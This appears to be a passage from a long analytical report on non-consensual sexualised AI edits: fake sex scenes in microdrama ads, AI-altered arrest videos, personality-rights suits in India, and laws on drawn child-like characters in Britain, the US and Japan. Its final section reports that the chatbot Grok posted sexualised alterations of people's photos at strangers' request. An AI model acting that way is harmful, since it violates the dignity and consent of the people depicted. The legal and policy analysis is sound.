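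Bhatia's advice became public on 8 October, five days after Jr NTR's post. *Broad 'Personality Rights' Claims Risk Free Speech* (Thapliyal, 2026) reports his arguments that personality rights cannot stand alone as a legal claim and that broad orders against unknown people endanger satire, memes and fan work. Even if the court accepts both arguments, explicit clips would gain little legal protection, because the criminal law on sexual material does not depend on personality rights.

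Performers may also be able to use Section 38B of the Copyright Act, which lets them object to a distortion of their performance that would harm their reputation. That wording suits an altered film scene well, because the edit starts from the actor's real performance.

### Other performers in 2026

*From Amitabh Bachchan to Janhvi Kapoor* (2026), a Hindustan Times explainer, describes the courts as taking a narrower approach to celebrities' personality rights, though much still seems to depend on the judge. Kapoor's sister Khushi, also an actress, used the same lawyers in a suit registered directly after Janhvi's. Outlook India reports that a different judge banned unlicensed merchandise and ordered the removal of online material that exploited Khushi's personality to sell goods.

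In April, the actor Arjun Kapoor obtained an order from the Delhi High Court against deepfakes and obscene AI content. The order also required Meta and Google to disclose details of the offending accounts, according to Telangana Today's *Delhi HC protects actor Arjun Kapoor’s personality rights* (2026). Thapliyal's *Delhi High Court Decrees Arjun Kapoor's Personality Rights Suit* (2026) reports that by 17 October he had won his suit before another judge of the same court. Janhvi Kapoor's August order did not require such disclosure, although account details are a natural starting point for tracing an anonymous maker.

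Sunainaa, who works mainly in Tamil films, described a different kind of fake in a statement carried by Prokerala's *Sunainaa to initiate criminal action against those responsible* (2026) on 27 October. She said someone had used AI to put her face onto obscene content. She announced criminal and civil proceedings against everyone who had made, published or circulated it, and warned that anyone who shared it further would also be liable.

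She described the fake video of her as a face swap. Section 38B would probably not help her, because the fake did not distort any performance of hers. She also had to deny any connection with the material, whereas anyone who doubted the "Chuttamalle" clip could compare it with the original song.

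## Television footage sexualised to attract viewers: microdrama advertisements and arrest videos

It is not known who made the "Chuttamalle" clip or why. The motive is easier to infer in two other cases from 2026, because in both, a sexualised clip led viewers to real footage. Advertisements for microdramas, which are serials made for phones, appeared to show actors in sexual scenes they had never filmed. TikTok users added fake scenes of police officers groping people to the start of real arrest videos.

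### How microdramas make money

A microdrama episode lasts a minute or two, and a season can have dozens. Early episodes are often free and end on cliffhangers, and viewers then have to pay to keep watching (Chan, 2026, *Is China’s $7 Billion AI Microdrama Addiction Machine the Future of Hollywood?*). Chinese microdramas reportedly earned $7 billion in 2024, more than the country's cinemas. The research firm Omdia expected microdramas to earn $1.5 billion in the United States in 2026, according to Interaksyon's *Microdramas boom in a shrinking Hollywood as studios chase a TikTok audience* (2026).

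The apps compete intensely and advertise heavily on social media. By some industry estimates, marketing a series can cost as much as making it, or more. A small change in how many people tap on an advertisement can therefore decide whether a series makes money. For example, if an app pays $10 to show an advertisement 1,000 times and the people who tap on it spend an average of $1 each, the app breaks even with ten taps and doubles its money with twenty.

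Those figures are invented, and people who come for a sex scene may well spend less than others once they realise the series has none. But the free episodes delay that discovery. By the time they end, a viewer may be following the plot, or may pay expecting the scene later.

### What the actors saw

Business Insider reported complaints from several actors in American microdramas. According to IBTimes UK's *Actors Alarmed After AI Ads Show Them In Sexual Scenes*, which summarises the report, Tess Dinerstein came across an advertisement for the series *How to Tame a Silver Fox*. It opened with a normal scene, then cut to what looked like explicit sexual content using her image. Dinerstein does not film nude scenes and worried that viewers would assume she did. She feared for her reputation and personal relationships, and said the advertisement "delegitimised the work I do".

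Faith Orta saw a TikTok advertisement that showed her character partly undressed, although the production had filmed no such footage. She said that AI used in this way "takes away the power over my own body". David Eves found a promotional video suggesting that he had taken part in a threesome scene, which never happened. Someone used AI to alter promotional images of Haley Lohrli's character. After the altered images circulated, she began to receive unwanted attention online.

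The actors are the main source for how these clips were made. IBTimes UK refers to "AI or edited marketing clips", so older methods may have been used. For instance, an editor could imply a threesome by using a body double and careful cutting. The method makes little difference to the actors, since viewers form the same false belief either way, but it could matter a good deal in a dispute over a contract that mentions only AI.

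Eves pointed out that "not everyone knows I didn't agree to do that". Viewers of these advertisements have more reason to assume the actor agreed than viewers of the "Chuttamalle" clip, because an advertisement for a series seems to come from its makers, whereas an explicit video from an anonymous account is easy to suspect. The advertisements are also harder to compare with the original, since a microdrama's scenes are spread over dozens of episodes, many of which cost money to watch, while anyone could look up the film song in a few minutes.

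### Who is responsible for the advertisements

Production companies have sometimes told actors that outside marketing teams made the advertisements. That may be true, since a marketing team that has to attract viewers has a reason to try something more sexual and may never have met the actors. But someone gave the team the footage, and someone paid to show the advertisements.

These may be different companies, which makes it difficult for an actor to hold anyone responsible. An actor usually has a contract with the production company, which can deny responsibility if another business made the advertisement. The actor has no agreement with that business. The app that sells the episodes may be yet another company, possibly in another country. The app gains from every viewer the advertisement brings in, whoever made it, which is a good argument for holding it responsible. An app could object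 that it runs too many advertisements to inspect each one, but it could also refuse to pay for any it has not approved.

IBTimes UK does not identify the maker of any of the advertisements. An advertisement should in principle be easier to trace than an ordinary post, because the social media company has a customer who paid for it. Meta also keeps a searchable public archive of advertisements. An actor who finds one of these clips therefore has good reason to record the advertiser's name before the clip disappears.

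### What contracts allow

Actors commonly sign contracts that give the producer broad control over the use of their image in promotion, because the producer needs to cut trailers and design posters without asking the whole cast each time. Trailers have long rearranged scenes to make a story look more exciting than it is, and an actor who agrees to these terms accepts that a kiss from episode 40 may appear in the first three seconds of an advertisement.

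It is unclear whether the same contract wording covers AI-generated scenes that nobody filmed. A producer can argue that the actor gave permission to use and alter their image for promotion, and that the contract makes no exception for AI. The actor can reply that promotional material used to come from the shoot, so neither side was thinking of invented sex scenes when they signed. The actor's reading seems much more natural, and French courts would probably favour it because they limit consent to the specific uses agreed.

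The American entertainment lawyer Jonathan Handel is less encouraging. He thinks such disputes are difficult to win unless the contract specifically restricts how the producer may alter or reuse a likeness. Whether an actor can get such a restriction, he said, depends on bargaining power.

Researchers quoted in the University of Sydney's *Werewolf exes and billionaire CEOs* found the microdrama industry far less regulated than older parts of the screen business. A producer in Los Angeles told them that unfair contracts for screenwriters were common, and the writers they interviewed had signed "buyout contracts" that ruled out further payment even if a series drew millions of views. This evidence is about writers, but actors often deal with the same companies. In Australia, the performers' union and the Casting Guild urged actors to check who was behind a vertical series (another name for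 a microdrama) before signing anything.

### The clauses some actors now obtain

Lohrli now insists on a clause that forbids this kind of manipulation, and she says producers have accepted it without dispute. Her experience seems to conflict with Handel's pessimism. Perhaps producers will give a known actor a promise that they would refuse a newcomer. They may also agree readily because they never planned to make such advertisements, or because they doubt that anyone would enforce the clause. One actor's experience can't show which explanation is right, but it suggests that asking for the clause is worthwhile.

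If such a clause forbids only changes made with AI, a producer could still use a body double. It would be safer to forbid any promotional material that adds nudity or sexual activity the actor did not perform, whatever the method. The clause also needs to deal with outside marketing teams, since they are not parties to the contract. The producer could promise to impose the same restriction on everyone who receives the footage, and to take responsibility if any of them break it.

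A right to approve advertisements before release would protect actors better still. Léa Seydoux had a similar right for *The Unknown* and could reject material during editing. This would be harder to arrange for a microdrama, because its marketers may want to try many versions of an advertisement quickly. An actor could instead ask to approve only sexual advertisements, which would cause little delay for a series without sex scenes.

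Some actors are considering registering their likeness as a trademark. This seems a weaker solution, because trademark law mainly prevents confusion about who is behind a product or endorses it. Enforcement is also uneven against companies that operate internationally.

### Union rules and the Equity letter

A union can give actors the bargaining power that most of them lack individually. In 2023, the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA reached an agreement that restricts the use of digital replicas without consent. But the agreement binds only the producers who are party to it, so it offers little protection to most microdrama actors, who work outside union contracts and are the least able to negotiate a clause of their own.

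The British actors' union Equity is instead asking the UK government to introduce personality rights, the kind of protection that Janhvi Kapoor relied on in Delhi. Judi Dench, Cate Blanchett, Kate Winslet and Ian McKellen are among those who signed its open letter, according to Euronews' *Judi Dench and Cate Blanchett among actors urging UK government* (2026), published on 30 November. The letter aims to combat "unauthorised and malicious" AI-generated digital replicas, according to Global News' *Cate Blanchett, Kate Winslet and more sign open letter against AI deepfakes* (2026).

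Such a right could solve one of the main problems in the microdrama cases, because an actor could use it against a marketing firm or an app without having a contract with either. It would also help performers who are not covered by a union agreement.

If performers could sign away the right, producers would probably add a waiver to their standard contracts, and an advertisement that an actor had never seen would count as authorised. The actors with the least bargaining power would then be no better off. Parliament could avoid this by making consent valid only for uses that the contract specifically describes. It would also have to consider the objection that Gautam Bhatia raised in Kapoor's case, that broad personality rights can endanger satire and fan work. A rule limited to sexual material would largely avoid that problem, though it would give Equity's members less than they are asking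 for.

### Arrest footage with a false opening

The TikTok videos show people who had never sought acting work. Copyleaks, a company that sells software for detecting AI content, found them in October 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Grotesque Engagement Farmers Are Using AI to Manipulate Real Arrest Footage*, reports that the videos show officers kissing and groping people during arrests, often while the person is handcuffed beside a police car. Most of those arrested are women, and a few are men. The original recordings appear to come from reality shows such as *D.U.I.*, a programme on the American channel TLC about drink-driving arrests.

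In each case, the maker put the altered clip at the start of a longer video of the arrest. Harrison Dupré infers from this that the fake was meant to get people scrolling past to stop and watch the rest. The inference is convincing, since someone who only wanted to circulate sexual fakes would have no need to add several minutes of ordinary police work afterwards.

The splice probably also makes the fake more believable. The real recording that follows shows the same people, clothes and car, so a viewer who doubted the opening might take the match as confirmation. With a microdrama advertisement, by contrast, the viewer has to open an app to see the real series.

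Copyleaks has a commercial interest in public concern about deepfakes, but its account of these videos still seems reliable because TikTok removed the examples that Harrison Dupré sent. Copyleaks had also found altered recordings of real people on TikTok earlier in the year. *Deepfake scams using Taylor Swift and Rihanna flood TikTok, report warns* (Bîzgă, 2026) describes advertisements in which scammers turned real celebrity interviews into fake endorsements.

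### An existing market for arrest videos

People were making money from footage of young women being arrested before anyone edited it with AI. ABA Journal's *YouTubers abuse FOIA for arrest footage of young women to gain clicks* describes YouTube channels that use freedom of information requests to get body-camera recordings from the police. The recordings mostly show women between 18 and 25, often drunk, and have attracted billions of views. These channels already chose their subjects for their age and sex, so a sexualised opening exaggerates an appeal the videos already had.

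AI-generated police and courtroom videos also have a large audience. Indicator's *Fake verdicts, fake lawyers* identified 24 YouTube channels devoted mainly to AI-generated legal, courtroom or body-camera scenes. The channels had more than 1.7 billion views in total, and some mixed in real footage.

The microdrama business has a more direct reason to use sexual bait than the TikTok accounts do, because it sells the episodes that follow. It is less clear how the TikTok accounts made money, or whether they did. Some platforms pay users directly for attention, as X does through a scheme that 404 Media's *Subtlefakes* describes as an easy way to make a small amount of money. An account can also build an audience first and find a use for it later.

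### Consent during an arrest

The microdrama actors had at least agreed to appear in a drama and to let the producer advertise it, and the dispute is about how far that agreement went. A person under arrest has not agreed to play a role. A release signed around the time of a drink-driving arrest is weak evidence of a considered choice. Even a valid release would be an agreement with the programme's makers and would give no permission to a stranger on TikTok.

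The videos falsely show an officer touching a detainee sexually, which would be serious misconduct and often a crime. In some, the detainee is also smiling, which makes the contact look welcome, although a person in handcuffs can't refuse freely. A real victim of such an assault might reasonably worry about how an audience used to these videos would respond to her complaint.

Copyleaks' chief executive, Alon Yamin, stressed that the officers, like the people they arrested, were real and were shown "doing things that never happened". A viewer who believes the clip will think that an identifiable officer abused someone in custody, and that false accusation could damage the officer more than the sexual content does.

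### Labels and disclaimers

Meta and TikTok say they prohibit sexual or misleading content and require users to disclose AI-generated material. Some of the arrest videos mentioned AI and carried a disclaimer saying they were for "entertainment use only with no harmful implication".

The disclaimer is of very little use because it describes the maker's intention, and the people in the video did not agree to become entertainment. The mention of AI is more useful, since it could correct a viewer's false belief if viewers notice it. But a general notice does not show which parts of a spliced video are artificial. Some viewers may conclude that the arrest was staged too, while others may decide that only the picture quality came from AI.

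Viewers who learn from a label that AI generated a scene in a microdrama advertisement may still assume that the actor gave permission, because the advertisement appears to come from the actor's employer. Dinerstein's objection would therefore be almost as strong as before. To address it, the label would have to say that she had not agreed to the scene, and no advertiser would publish that.

For sexual material of this kind, the ban matters more than the labelling rule. TikTok removed the examples that Harrison Dupré flagged and referred her to its guidelines on clear labelling. The labelling rule alone could not justify removing every such video, since some already disclosed the use of AI. If TikTok treated the missing label as the main fault, a maker could comply by adding one, which would not help the people in the video.

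### How well the platforms enforce their rules

Removing only the examples that a journalist sends in is a slow way to enforce a rule, and TikTok doesn't always remove those. When reporters flagged 102 AI videos of real people who had died, mostly in tragic circumstances, TikTok deleted 41 of them, about 40%, according to Indicator's *Digital desecrations*. Some of the other 61 may have been within the rules. Slow enforcement matters because a realistic fake can find a large audience on TikTok. NPR's *This TikTok video is fake* (2025) describes a copy, viewed more than 200,000 times, in which an apparently AI-generated speaker repeated another creator's words exactly.

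ISD's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) reports that more than 600 identical advertisements for nudification tools reached British users of Facebook and Instagram between April and July 2025, although Meta had committed to keeping such advertisements out. This gives reason to doubt that platforms police advertisements well, as they ought to, since they can examine them before showing them and earn money from each one. Identical copies should be the easiest kind to catch, because a platform that recognises the first can easily block the rest. A microdrama advertisement that opens with an ordinary scene is harder to detect, especially if a reviewer looks only at the beginning.

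### Getting the videos removed

The US Take It Down Act lets people demand the removal of non-consensual intimate images of themselves, including AI-generated ones. Platforms have 48 hours after a valid request to remove the images and any identical copies they know of. The Federal Trade Commission began enforcing this duty on 19 May 2026, and platforms can face a penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to Resemble AI's *The Deepfake Watchlist* (2026). The commission sent warning letters to companies including Meta and TikTok.

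The Act could cover Dinerstein's advertisement if the explicit part showed nudity or a sexual act. Any defence that she consented through her contract looks weak, because the Act defines consent as a conscious and voluntary authorisation, and she did not know that the scene existed. Orta's case would depend on how much of her character's body was visible. The arrest videos are probably outside the Act, since its definition of an intimate image requires nudity or sexually explicit conduct, and kissing or groping a clothed person would not normally qualify. The 48-hour deadline would then not apply, even to a video that makes an officer look like a sex offender.

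Copyright may work better for the arrest videos. The company that owns the original programme can ask TikTok to remove the whole video as an unauthorised copy, without arguing about how sexual it is. The person under arrest cannot do this, because appearing in footage does not give someone copyright in it, but they could ask the owner to act. Copyright is less likely to help microdrama actors, because the production company or the app normally owns the footage, and one of them may have ordered the advertisement.

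TikTok introduced another remedy worldwide on 20 November 2026, a month after the report on the arrest videos: a likeness detection tool that lets people find and report AI-generated content that uses their image without consent. Users first prove their identity through an outside service and can then receive notifications (Kitson, *TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes*, 2026). The tool is for politicians and accounts with many followers (CNA, *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally*, 2026). CP24's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026) connects the launch with concern about disinformation before the 2027 European elections.

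A microdrama star with a big following might qualify for TikTok's tool, but someone who appeared once in a programme about drink-driving almost certainly would not. TikTok could open the tool to everyone, but it would then have to check the identities and handle the facial data of far more people, which carries its own privacy risks. Until it does, people in the arrest videos depend on somebody recognising them and telling them. Anyone who objects publicly must also confirm that they are the person in the footage, which draws attention to an arrest that other people may have forgotten.

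## Animated and other fictional characters, including those who look like children

Unlike the people in the arrest videos, who could object even if they had no easy way to get the videos removed, a character who exists only as a drawing or computer model cannot object. If sexualising such a character wrongs anyone, it wrongs someone else, such as a performer, a creator or a viewer. Characters who look like children need separate treatment because some countries criminalise sexual images of them even when no real child appears.

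### Adult characters and the missing victim

Janhvi Kapoor's argument about consent does not apply to an animated queen, because a fictional character cannot give or refuse consent. The queen also has no real family or employer who might recognise her in a clip and think less of her.

Defenders of sexual fan work can also point to its history. From the 1920s Americans passed around cheap pornographic booklets about newspaper cartoon characters. In the 1970s fans of *Star Trek*, many of them women, began writing love stories about Captain Kirk and Mr Spock, and Japanese fans have sold erotic comics about borrowed characters for decades. This history suggests that many people value erotic stories as a way to explore relationships that the original left out, though it doesn't make the practice right. A ban on all sexual use of fictional characters would end much of that writing and drawing.

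Unlike most fan work, an AI edit can pass for the original. Fan drawings are usually recognisable as fan work, and written stories don't show anyone's body. The tradition of fan work therefore supports edits less well than drawings. If the character is an adult and isn't based on or played by a real performer, a clear label would remove most of this difference. Labels did little for the microdrama actors, who hadn't consented, but in this case there is no performer whose consent is needed.

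Parody gives some edits a better defence. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), the US Supreme Court said that a parodist may borrow from a work to comment on it. An edit that turns a famously chaste hero into a hopeless seducer might mock the original's prudishness, but one that only undresses him is much less of a comment on the film. Even a parodist can copy too much. In *Walt Disney Productions v. Air Pirates* (1978), a federal appeals court ruled against artists who put Disney characters into an adult underground comic, because they had copied more of the drawings than their parody needed. An edit of existing footage copies even more, since most of the frame is the original.

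### Performers, creators and young viewers

A voice actor whose voice stays in an edit has much the same complaint as a performer on screen. Removing the sound answers that complaint, but adding a new voice cloned from the actor's would raise it again.

The objection is weaker for motion capture, in which a computer-generated figure copies a performer's recorded movements. Few viewers could identify a performer from a walk, and an edit that invents new movement may keep nothing of the performance. The objection is strong again if the designers gave the character the performer's face, as in some video games, because the edit then depicts the performer, however fantastic the costume.

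Creators can object that the edit misrepresents their work. An animator who spent years on a family film may reasonably dislike seeing it turned into pornography, and may suffer professionally if viewers believe the studio made the scene. Dislike alone is too broad a basis for the objection, because it would also let creators forbid hostile reviews and unflattering parodies. The objection is much stronger against edits that look authentic, because they falsely present the scene as the creators' work.

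The interests of children who watch the originals are more pressing. A child who searches for a favourite character could find an explicit edit with the right title and a familiar picture. Keeping such clips on sites that check ages could solve this without a ban. But on an ordinary video platform, the character's name and appearance attract children, so the platform has good reason to remove the clips even if adults may lawfully make them.

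The objections to edits of adult characters mostly concern deception, real performers and careless distribution. None of them shows that a clearly labelled edit wrongs anyone if it is made for adults and doesn't use any performer's voice or face.

### Characters who look like children

An explicit edit of a child character in a live-action film is sexual material about the real child who plays the role. The harder arguments are about characters who are entirely drawn or generated.

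The main argument against punishing such images is that nobody abused a child to make them. The US Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), when it struck down parts of a 1996 law against images that only appeared to show minors. Hall and Carpenter (2026) extend it in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, written on behalf of Eddie Seaton, an Arkansas man convicted over anime images. They argue that a cartoon comes only from the artist's imagination and that no viewer could mistake it for a real child.

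One reply is that adults can use the images on real children. Prosecutors in Wisconsin allege that Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, generated sexual images of children who do not exist and sent some to a minor on Instagram. The Supreme Court considered this danger in 2002 and thought that governments should punish the adult who misuses an image rather than ban the image for everyone. Anderegg's case fits that approach quite well, since he faces a separate charge for sending the images. But the approach depends on somebody discovering the contact, and investigators found Anderegg only because Meta reported his message.

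Another reply concerns the material's effect on viewers. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it, holds in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) that AI-generated material fuels sexual interest in children and increases the risk of contact offending. That publication is mainly about realistic images. The claim may hold for cartoons too, but evidence about realistic images does not automatically apply to them.

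The IWF also points out that people can train image generators on photographs of real abuse, which harms the survivors again. This is a strong objection to those generators and everything they produce, including cartoons, but it does not apply to drawings made by hand.

One can also object that the images treat children as objects of sexual interest, and that this is wrong in itself, whatever the consequences. Civil libertarians would answer that the state should not imprison people for fantasies, an argument that has some force in a criminal trial. But a provider takes away nobody's liberty by refusing to let its video model produce these images, and almost no legitimate film needs an explicit scene with a child character. Providers should refuse these edits for drawn characters as well as real children.

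A character's official age does not answer the objections above, which all depend on what the picture shows. Some people cite that age to defend sexual images of childlike characters, for example by saying that a character who looks ten is a spirit several centuries old. British law also goes by what the picture shows.

### The law in England, Wales and Northern Ireland

Section 62 of the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009* (2009) makes it an offence to possess a "prohibited image of a child". Prosecutors have to prove three things about the image:

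- It is pornographic, meaning that one must reasonably assume somebody produced it solely or mainly for sexual arousal.
- It focuses solely or mainly on a child's genitals or anal region, or portrays one of the sexual acts that the section lists.
- It is "grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise of an obscene character".

The official notes to the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009* explain that a child is anyone under 18, real or imaginary. A figure with some adult features still counts as a child if the predominant impression is of a child. The maximum sentence is three years, and a prosecution needs the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions. A person has a defence if they had a legitimate reason to possess the image, did not know or have cause to suspect what it was, or received it unasked and did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

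Images in a film classified by the British Board of Film Classification are normally exempt, which protects someone who owns an ordinary disc of a drama on a difficult subject. The exemption does not cover altered versions, so someone who adds an explicit scene to a classified cartoon loses it.

Under the Act, courts must also consider an image in its context. An image that would be pornographic on its own may not be if it is integral to a story. Leaving an edited scene inside the full film seems unlikely to help its maker, because a scene that a stranger added for arousal is hardly integral to the original story.

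Section 62 covers only images that do not look like photographs. Realistic images fall under the Protection of Children Act 1978, which carries up to ten years in prison for making or distributing them. *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children*, the CPS guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, says they should treat an image as a photograph if it would look like one when printed, however it was made. The 1978 Act also covers tracings and other images derived from photographs, so converting footage of a real child actor into a cartoon does not move it into the less serious section 62 category.

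The 1978 Act requires only that an image be indecent, a much lower threshold than section 62's. A suggestive edit of a drawn child would often fall outside section 62, while a realistic version might be criminal under the 1978 Act.

Some scholars think that section 62 already covers too much. *Possession of prohibited images of children* (2013), published three years after the offence came into force, argues for narrowing its scope. *Freedom of Expression in Cyberspace and the Coroner’s and Justice Act 2009* warns that people accept such laws without question because they assume the laws will never apply to them. The requirement for the Director's consent gives some protection against trivial prosecutions, but it does not help an artist who wants to know in advance whether a drawing is lawful.

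### The law in the United States

Congress created the American offence in 2003 in response to the *Free Speech Coalition* ruling. The text, in govinfo's *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*, covers "a visual depiction of any kind, including a drawing, cartoon, sculpture, or painting", and the minor does not have to exist. Prosecutors can prove the offence by showing either that the image depicts a minor in sexually explicit conduct and is obscene, or that it appears to depict a minor in one of a narrower group of graphic acts and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

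They must also prove that the defendant acted knowingly and that the offence had a link to interstate or foreign commerce, which use of the internet will usually establish. Producing, distributing or receiving such an image carries five to twenty years in prison for a first offence. Simple possession carries a lower penalty, and a person with fewer than three images has a defence if they promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police.

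For a work to be legally obscene, a jury must find that the average person, applying community standards, would think the work as a whole appeals to a prurient (roughly, unhealthy) interest in sex. The work must also depict sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and, as a whole, lack serious value.

According to Hall and Carpenter, a Senate report in 2003 predicted that entirely virtual material would remain too expensive to make for the foreseeable future, so most images would still involve real children. Generative AI has proved that prediction wrong, but this does not settle whether a cartoon that nobody could mistake for a photograph should be treated the same way.

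Courts have so far applied the statute to cartoons. According to the Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), officers found three anime images on Seaton's computer, and a jury convicted him of receiving obscene representations of child abuse. The jury also convicted him of possessing child pornography found among deleted files. The appeals court rejected his argument that the minor in the anime images had to be real. In March 2026, Hall and Carpenter asked the Supreme Court to hear the case.

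On 25 August 2026 another appeals court limited the statute. Judge Lee (2026), in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, upheld the dismissal of the charge that Anderegg possessed the images at home. The Supreme Court ruled in 1969 that people may keep obscene material in their homes. It later made an exception for images of real children, but prosecutors conceded that Anderegg's images neither showed a real child nor could be linked to one. Lee wrote that the court had concerns about the lines these precedents drew but that "we are not free to redraw them ourselves".

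The decision offers narrow protection. Anderegg still faces charges of producing the images, distributing them and sending them to a minor. Downloading an image also counts as receiving it, which was the offence in Seaton's case. So a person who generates an explicit edit of a child character may have a right to keep it at home but could still be prosecuted for making it.

That is an odd result, and several lawyers want the Supreme Court to revisit it. One judge in the case wrote separately that courts would benefit from new guidance, according to *7th Circuit* (Mealey's, 2026). *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (Calvert, 2026) also calls on the Supreme Court to clarify the law. The case for change is strongest for images that look exactly like photographs. Unlike obvious cartoons, these may lead investigators to search for a child who does not exist, or fail to search for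 one who does.

### A looser rule in Japan

Japan's child pornography law, passed in 1999, protects only real children, so it doesn't cover an invented character in a comic or animated film. It applies to photographs, electronic records and other media that show a person under 18 in a sexual act, in certain kinds of sexual touching, or wholly or partly naked in a sexually arousing way. Since 2014, possessing such material to satisfy one's own sexual curiosity has also been punishable by up to a year in prison.

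In Britain, how the law treats an image depends largely on how realistic it is, but in Japan it also depends on whether the image shows a real child. In 2020 Japan's Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had made computer-generated images from photographs of a real girl. An AI edit of a real child actor could therefore be child pornography in Japan, while an equally realistic picture of an invented child would not be.

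Drawings can still break Japan's general obscenity law, which forbids distributing or publicly displaying obscene material and carries a maximum sentence of two years in prison. The offence does not depend on the character's age, and merely owning an obscene drawing is not a crime.

| | England, Wales and Northern Ireland | United States (federal law) | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a real child exist? | No | No | Yes, for child pornography |
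| Main test for a cartoon | Pornographic, obscene in character, and showing listed content | Obscene, or graphic and without serious value | General obscenity law only |
| Keeping a cartoon at home | Offence | Offence in the statute, but the *Anderegg* ruling protects wholly virtual images | No offence |

The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* notes that AI-generated abuse imagery is legal in some EU member states. A planned directive would make producing and distributing it a crime throughout the EU.

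### What the Internet Watch Foundation counted

The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* reports 3,443 AI-generated videos for 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. All 3,443 looked photorealistic, so these figures are not evidence about cartoon characters. The IWF found only one further AI video in the "prohibited" category, which covers cartoons and other non-photographic images.

Still images follow a similar pattern. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports 4,586 realistic AI images in 2025. Including videos, the IWF acted on 8,029 realistic AI items and 82 prohibited ones, so non-photographic material made up about 1% of the total. It may be more common online than this suggests, because the total depends partly on where the analysts look and what the public reports.

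The same caution applies to the rise in videos, because the IWF counts only the material its analysts have seen and assessed. Even so, a change in search methods seems unlikely to explain an increase from 13 to 3,443. The IWF suggests that the release of several open-weight video models in 2025 contributed, and its analysts saw offenders adopt them quickly. AI videos were only about 5% of the 63,682 criminal videos the IWF assessed that year.

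AI videos of child sexual abuse often include real and recognisable victims, according to the IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026), though some show children who do not exist. The first AI videos that the IWF encountered, in early 2024, were edits of existing footage in which someone had put a known victim's face into adult pornography. Analysts sometimes recognise a video as artificial only because they already know the child.

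The IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). This count excludes video, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026), so the 2025 total remains the latest for videos. The 40% rise is based on a 2025 figure of 4,512 images, according to Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). The IWF's own annual page lists 4,586 images for 2025, which would make the rise 38%.

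Children's own reports give more direct evidence of harm to real people. Report Remove, a British service that helps children get sexual images of themselves taken down, had received 420 reports of apparently faked or altered images by early October 2026, according to InternetUA. The total for all of 2025 was 397.

### What copyright and trademark owners can do

The copyright owner of a film can control copies and adaptations of it, and an edit of existing footage is normally both. The owner can ask a platform to remove the edit, as the owners of the arrest programmes could, and can also sue the person who made it or, in some circumstances, the provider of the tool.

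American courts also protect distinctive characters separately from the films they appear in. In *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), a case about replicas of the Batmobile, a federal appeals court asked whether a character has physical and conceptual qualities, stays recognisable across appearances and is especially distinctive. Character copyright matters most when a model generates a new scene, because the owner has an easier case against an edited scene in which the original footage is still visible.

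Hollywood studios began using these rights against AI companies in 2025. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June, and Warner Bros. Discovery filed its own suit in September. That month all three sued MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo AI. They accused the companies of copying protected characters and helping users copy them. Midjourney has relied on fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission.

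Disney and Universal also argued that Midjourney already had technical measures against violence and nudity, so it could have blocked their characters too. Blocking famous characters in hosted tools could prevent many sexualised edits of them. In February 2026 Disney took the quicker route of sending ByteDance a letter demanding that it stop using Disney characters in Seedance 2.0, the model behind the fake fight between Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt. ByteDance said it would strengthen its safeguards.

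These disputes are about unlicensed copying, and sexual content is at most a side issue. A studio that wins may choose to license its characters to the same company. A studio might also ignore an obscure explicit edit that the character's voice actor finds unbearable. A filter that blocks every use of a character would also stop harmless fan videos.

Trademark law protects names and images that identify who made a product. The owner of a famous mark can object to a use that harms the mark's reputation, which lawyers call tarnishment. This claim can succeed where a copyright claim fails, as in *Pillsbury v. Milky Way Productions* (1981). A sex magazine had printed a picture of Pillsbury's dough characters in a sexual scene. The court treated the picture as fair use under copyright law but found that it broke a Georgia law against damaging a trademark's distinctiveness. Federal law now exempts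 non-commercial uses and some parodies, so a free clip from an anonymous fan may be exempt, while a paid site that advertises with a famous cartoon character is easier to sue.

Creators may have moral rights, which protect an author's connection to a work even after someone else buys the copyright. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, lets authors object to a distortion that would harm their honour or reputation. An explicit edit of a family film is a fairly clear example. British law gives this right to the author of a drawing and the director of a film but lets them waive it, and studios can require the waiver in their contracts. The American statute on moral rights excludes films.

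In 1999 the Tokyo District Court ruled for the games company Konami against the seller of a pornographic fan animation about one of its characters, a high-school girl. The court found that the video infringed Konami's copyright and its moral right to keep the character intact. Japan's child pornography law did not apply to the character, because she was not a real child, but Konami could still stop the sale.

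That protection depends on the owner being willing to sue, and it ends when the copyright expires. The earliest version of Mickey Mouse entered the US public domain in 2024, so Disney can no longer use copyright to stop people from adapting that version, whatever they add to it.

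## Grok on X: sexualised edits at scale and the company's response

In late December 2025, X users began sexualising large numbers of people's photographs with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned X. Typically, someone had posted a selfie or a picture from a night out, and a stranger replied asking Grok to alter it. The Grok account then posted the altered version in the same thread, where the person's friends and followers could see it. Most of the people targeted had no studio to sue on their behalf, as Disney can when someone misuses one of its characters.

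The users altered photographs rather than film footage, so few of the results were sexualised edits in the strict sense. But several groups counted the results at the time, which makes the episode unusually good evidence of what happens when a large provider offers an easy editing tool with few limits.

### How the wave began

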